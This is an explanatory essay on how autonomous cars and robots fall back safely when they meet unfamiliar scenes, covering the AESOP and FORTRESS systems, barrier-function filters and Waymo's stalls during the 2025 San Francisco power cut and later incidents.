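One helpful assumption is that every unfamiliar input is at least some distance d from every familiar one. A detector can then flag anything more than d/2 from its nearest training example, and it will make no mistakes once the training examples are dense enough. But engineers have to choose a measure of distance in which such a gap exists. Measured in pixels, the lorry with traffic lights may be closer to an ordinary lorry than two ordinary lorries are to each other.

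A detector's false-alarm rate and the share of objects it detects describe its performance on the unknown objects and roads in a particular test. Both can vary widely between tests. LR's rates, for example, were 0.2% in one test and 100% in another.

### Slowing, stopping and pulling over

When a car can't continue driving normally, it needs a fallback. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the end point of a fallback the minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't complete its trip. At level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, which include driverless taxis, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without relying on a person to take over.

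"Minimal" is relative, since the standard does not require the car to stop in a safe place. Depending on the situation, the car may halt in its lane or leave the traffic altogether. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, has the car slow down in its lane with its hazard lights on if the driver ignores a request to take over. It normally limits braking to 4 m/s², at which a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 96 metres to stop.

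Fallbacks that move the car further out of traffic require it to interpret more of the scene. Slowing down requires little information and gives the car time, unless the danger is behind it. Stopping in the lane requires only slightly more, but it blocks traffic and may lead to a rear-end collision. Pulling over requires the car to find the edge of the road and steer through a scene its software has just failed to interpret. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

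A remote person can recognise things that the software does not, but remote help takes time and needs a working data connection. Companies use it in different ways. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car, and the software continues to drive.

### Asking a language model which fallback to use

AESOP uses a language model for a similar purpose. After its fast monitor raises an alarm, a larger model receives a description of the scene and decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of several fallbacks engineers have defined. For a delivery drone, the fallbacks might be landing in a field or a car park.

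The robot keeps moving while the model works, and by the time the answer arrives, the chosen fallback may be out of reach. AESOP therefore plans a path to every fallback and requires all these paths to begin with the same control commands u:

u¹_k = u²_k = … = u^d_k for k = 0, …, K

Here d is the number of fallbacks and K is the longest time, in steps, that the language model may take. This is the shared opening of a contingency plan, and the model's delay sets its length. The shared opening usually makes the robot slow down. Sinha and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the robot can always reach the fallback the model chooses.

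They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying at about 2.5 m/s and allowed the model 1.5 seconds to respond. The drone reached the chosen fallback in all 500 scenarios. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started looking for a path only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%.

A separate test, using written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, examined whether the model chose well, which the 100% figure does not show. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, was close to guessing, at 52% and 46%. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the alarm because the drone had no record of one, and GPT-3.5 correctly let the landing continue. A car needs this second stage to dismiss harmless oddities.

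Delay is a bigger problem for cars than for slow drones. On the drone's hardware, detecting objects and computing MPNet's features took about 0.05 seconds. Mistral, which did best on the driving scenes, took 0.32 seconds for its features alone. GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to produce its step-by-step answers, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and 262 metres in 18.9 seconds. Newer models can be faster, but the guarantee still requires an upper limit on the delay. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do when an answer comes too late.

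### Preparing fallbacks in advance

FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does the slow work before an emergency. While a robot is operating normally, the system uses a vision-language model to identify places that fit a general strategy, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car, and stores their positions. Another model lists ways things could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

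FORTRESS then has to tell quickly which parts of a scene match an item φ on that list. It converts φ and the description of whatever is near a point into vectors, and measures the distance between them as 1 minus their cosine similarity. It marks the point as dangerous if the distance is below a limit Δ_φ, which engineers set so that at least a share 1 − α of known safe descriptions lie beyond it. With ten items on the list, the total false alarm rate can reach 10α, so limits that each wrongly flag 1% of safe descriptions could together flag up to 10%.

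This method can detect dangerous combinations. In a room under construction, a legged robot using FORTRESS treated a person and a ladder as safe individually, but flagged a person on a ladder as a possible injury to a worker. None of its stored safe descriptions included such an accident.

For cars, Ganai and colleagues used only written scene descriptions in their tests, without images or driving. The table compares versions of FORTRESS that use different models to produce the lists of numbers with language models that directly answered whether the scene was safe.

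| Method | Dangerous scenes flagged (%) | Safe scenes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with OpenAI's embedding model | 83 | 2 |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI's | 81 | 2 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 65 | 10 |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 88 | 15 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 73 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 100 | 77 |

FORTRESS raised few false alarms, but even with the best model it missed about a sixth of the dangerous scenes. Different models also did best on different tests. On the legged robot's data, OpenAI's model flagged 51% of dangerous scenes and 18% of safe ones, while Qwen2, the weakest model on car scenes, flagged 82% of dangerous scenes and 2% of safe ones. A company would have to choose a model before it knew which unusual scenes its cars would encounter.

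In an emergency, FORTRESS searches for a path that avoids every dangerous area and leads to a stored place. If it finds none, it tries the next place or strategy, and it can record which hazards ruled out each one. This is closer to a test for a missing counterpart than any measure of strangeness, because it checks the available actions against the scene. In a simulated city, a drone that had to land on a roof succeeded more than 90% of the time. It failed only when people, vehicles or other hazards occupied every roof.

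Preparing in advance saves a lot of time in an emergency. On a real drone, finding places to land took 5.8 seconds and listing possible failures took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. The work left for the emergency took about 1.3 seconds, nearly all of it spent planning the path. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 18 metres in that time, so it should already be slowing down.

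Roads are a harder setting than rooftops. Another vehicle may occupy a stored parking space by the time the car needs it, and Ganai and colleagues leave moving targets, such as a gap in the next lane, to future work. A drone can hover while it looks for an alternative, but a car that waits in its lane obstructs traffic. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to detect dangers, so it doesn't help with those the monitor misses.

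### Steering back to familiar conditions

Sometimes a robot's own movements make its surroundings unfamiliar, as when a car drifts out of its lane and its cameras record the road from an angle that never occurred in training. The robot may then be able to move back to a familiar position instead of stopping.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, whose co-authors include McAllister, designed a filter that tries to prevent the drift. They train a function B to be positive in states that resemble safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere. At each moment, the filter chooses the command u closest to the one the policy wants:

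minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to dB/dt + γ(B) ≥ 0

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The condition lets B fall while the robot is well inside familiar territory but not once B reaches zero. The researchers had no recordings of accidents from which to learn where B should be negative. They therefore took commands that the demonstrators would hardly ever have given and used a learned model to predict the state one step later. In two simulated tasks with camera images, the filter kept the robot closer to the demonstrations and made it safer.

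Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, instead return a robot to the kinds of states it saw in training after it has left them. They estimate how common the robot's current state was in training and use that to blend the normal policy with a recovery policy that moves towards more common states. This let a real robot arm resume its task after someone pushed it away. Blending suits an arm in open space better than a car, because averaging two routes around an obstacle can steer the car into it.

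Both methods can help when a car has drifted off course, but not when its surroundings have changed, because no steering correction will make a burning tunnel familiar. Both also avoid unfamiliar states, so a robot might refuse to enter a harmless corridor because of its black ceiling.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

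A dark traffic light has a familiar counterpart in the four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's cars already treated it as one. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that the junction is safe to cross. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, the answers took longer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals.

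The software had therefore found a counterpart, but the cars stalled because the check on whether to trust it failed. Such a check works well when requests come from different places for unrelated reasons, but during a power cut much of the fleet meets the same unusual scene at once. Even a modest overload can then turn a brief check into a long stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people can each answer two requests a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person.

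Stopped cars also got in the way of emergency services. At 5:46 p.m., San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. He sent five messages in three hours about cars in different parts of the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive replied that Waymo's teams had cleared all the locations before 7 p.m.

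In the foreign sign example, an unnecessary stop had a fixed penalty. The power cut shows that the penalty can depend on where the car stops and how many others have stopped. One taxi waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens can block a district. If stopping blocks a fire engine, the penalty could easily be high enough to make driving on the better choice in the sign example.

Smart Cities Dive reports that during the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so they could return to their depots in waves. It then announced a fleet-wide software update to help the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also describes this update. Waymo also said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

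Fewer confirmation requests should shorten queues, but the car also loses a check that might have caught a mistake. Another option would be a time limit. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds, the car could cross using the four-way-stop rule if its sensors showed a clear gap, and otherwise pull over before the junction. This would also be one answer to the question AESOP's designers left open. A time limit works at a dark signal because the car already has a reasonable default, which it would not have in the burning tunnel.

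Two critics quoted in Cyprus Mail wanted more than a software update. Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including rules on backup staff for a catastrophic failure. California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the incident.

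### Later stoppages

Cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio trapped dozens of Waymo cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. The traffic would have held up human drivers too, so the incident doesn't show that the software misread anything. But a car with an empty battery can't pull over or make way for an ambulance, so a stopped car may lose its other fallbacks.

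Another Waymo car, with passengers inside, drove over a lit firework that evening. Nobody was hurt. A firework burning on the road has a usable counterpart, because the car could have stopped for it as it would for any other obstacle. The software either didn't detect it or treated it as harmless to drive over.

Floods are closer to a case with no counterpart. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describes cars that stalled after heavy rain left water up to three feet (0.9 metres) deep in some places. A camera sees only the surface, which can look much the same over a puddle as over deep water. A car that stops at the edge is usually safe, and a picture of a closed road would be enough to make it stop. But if the water is rising around the car, it should not stay there and may have to reverse or turn round.
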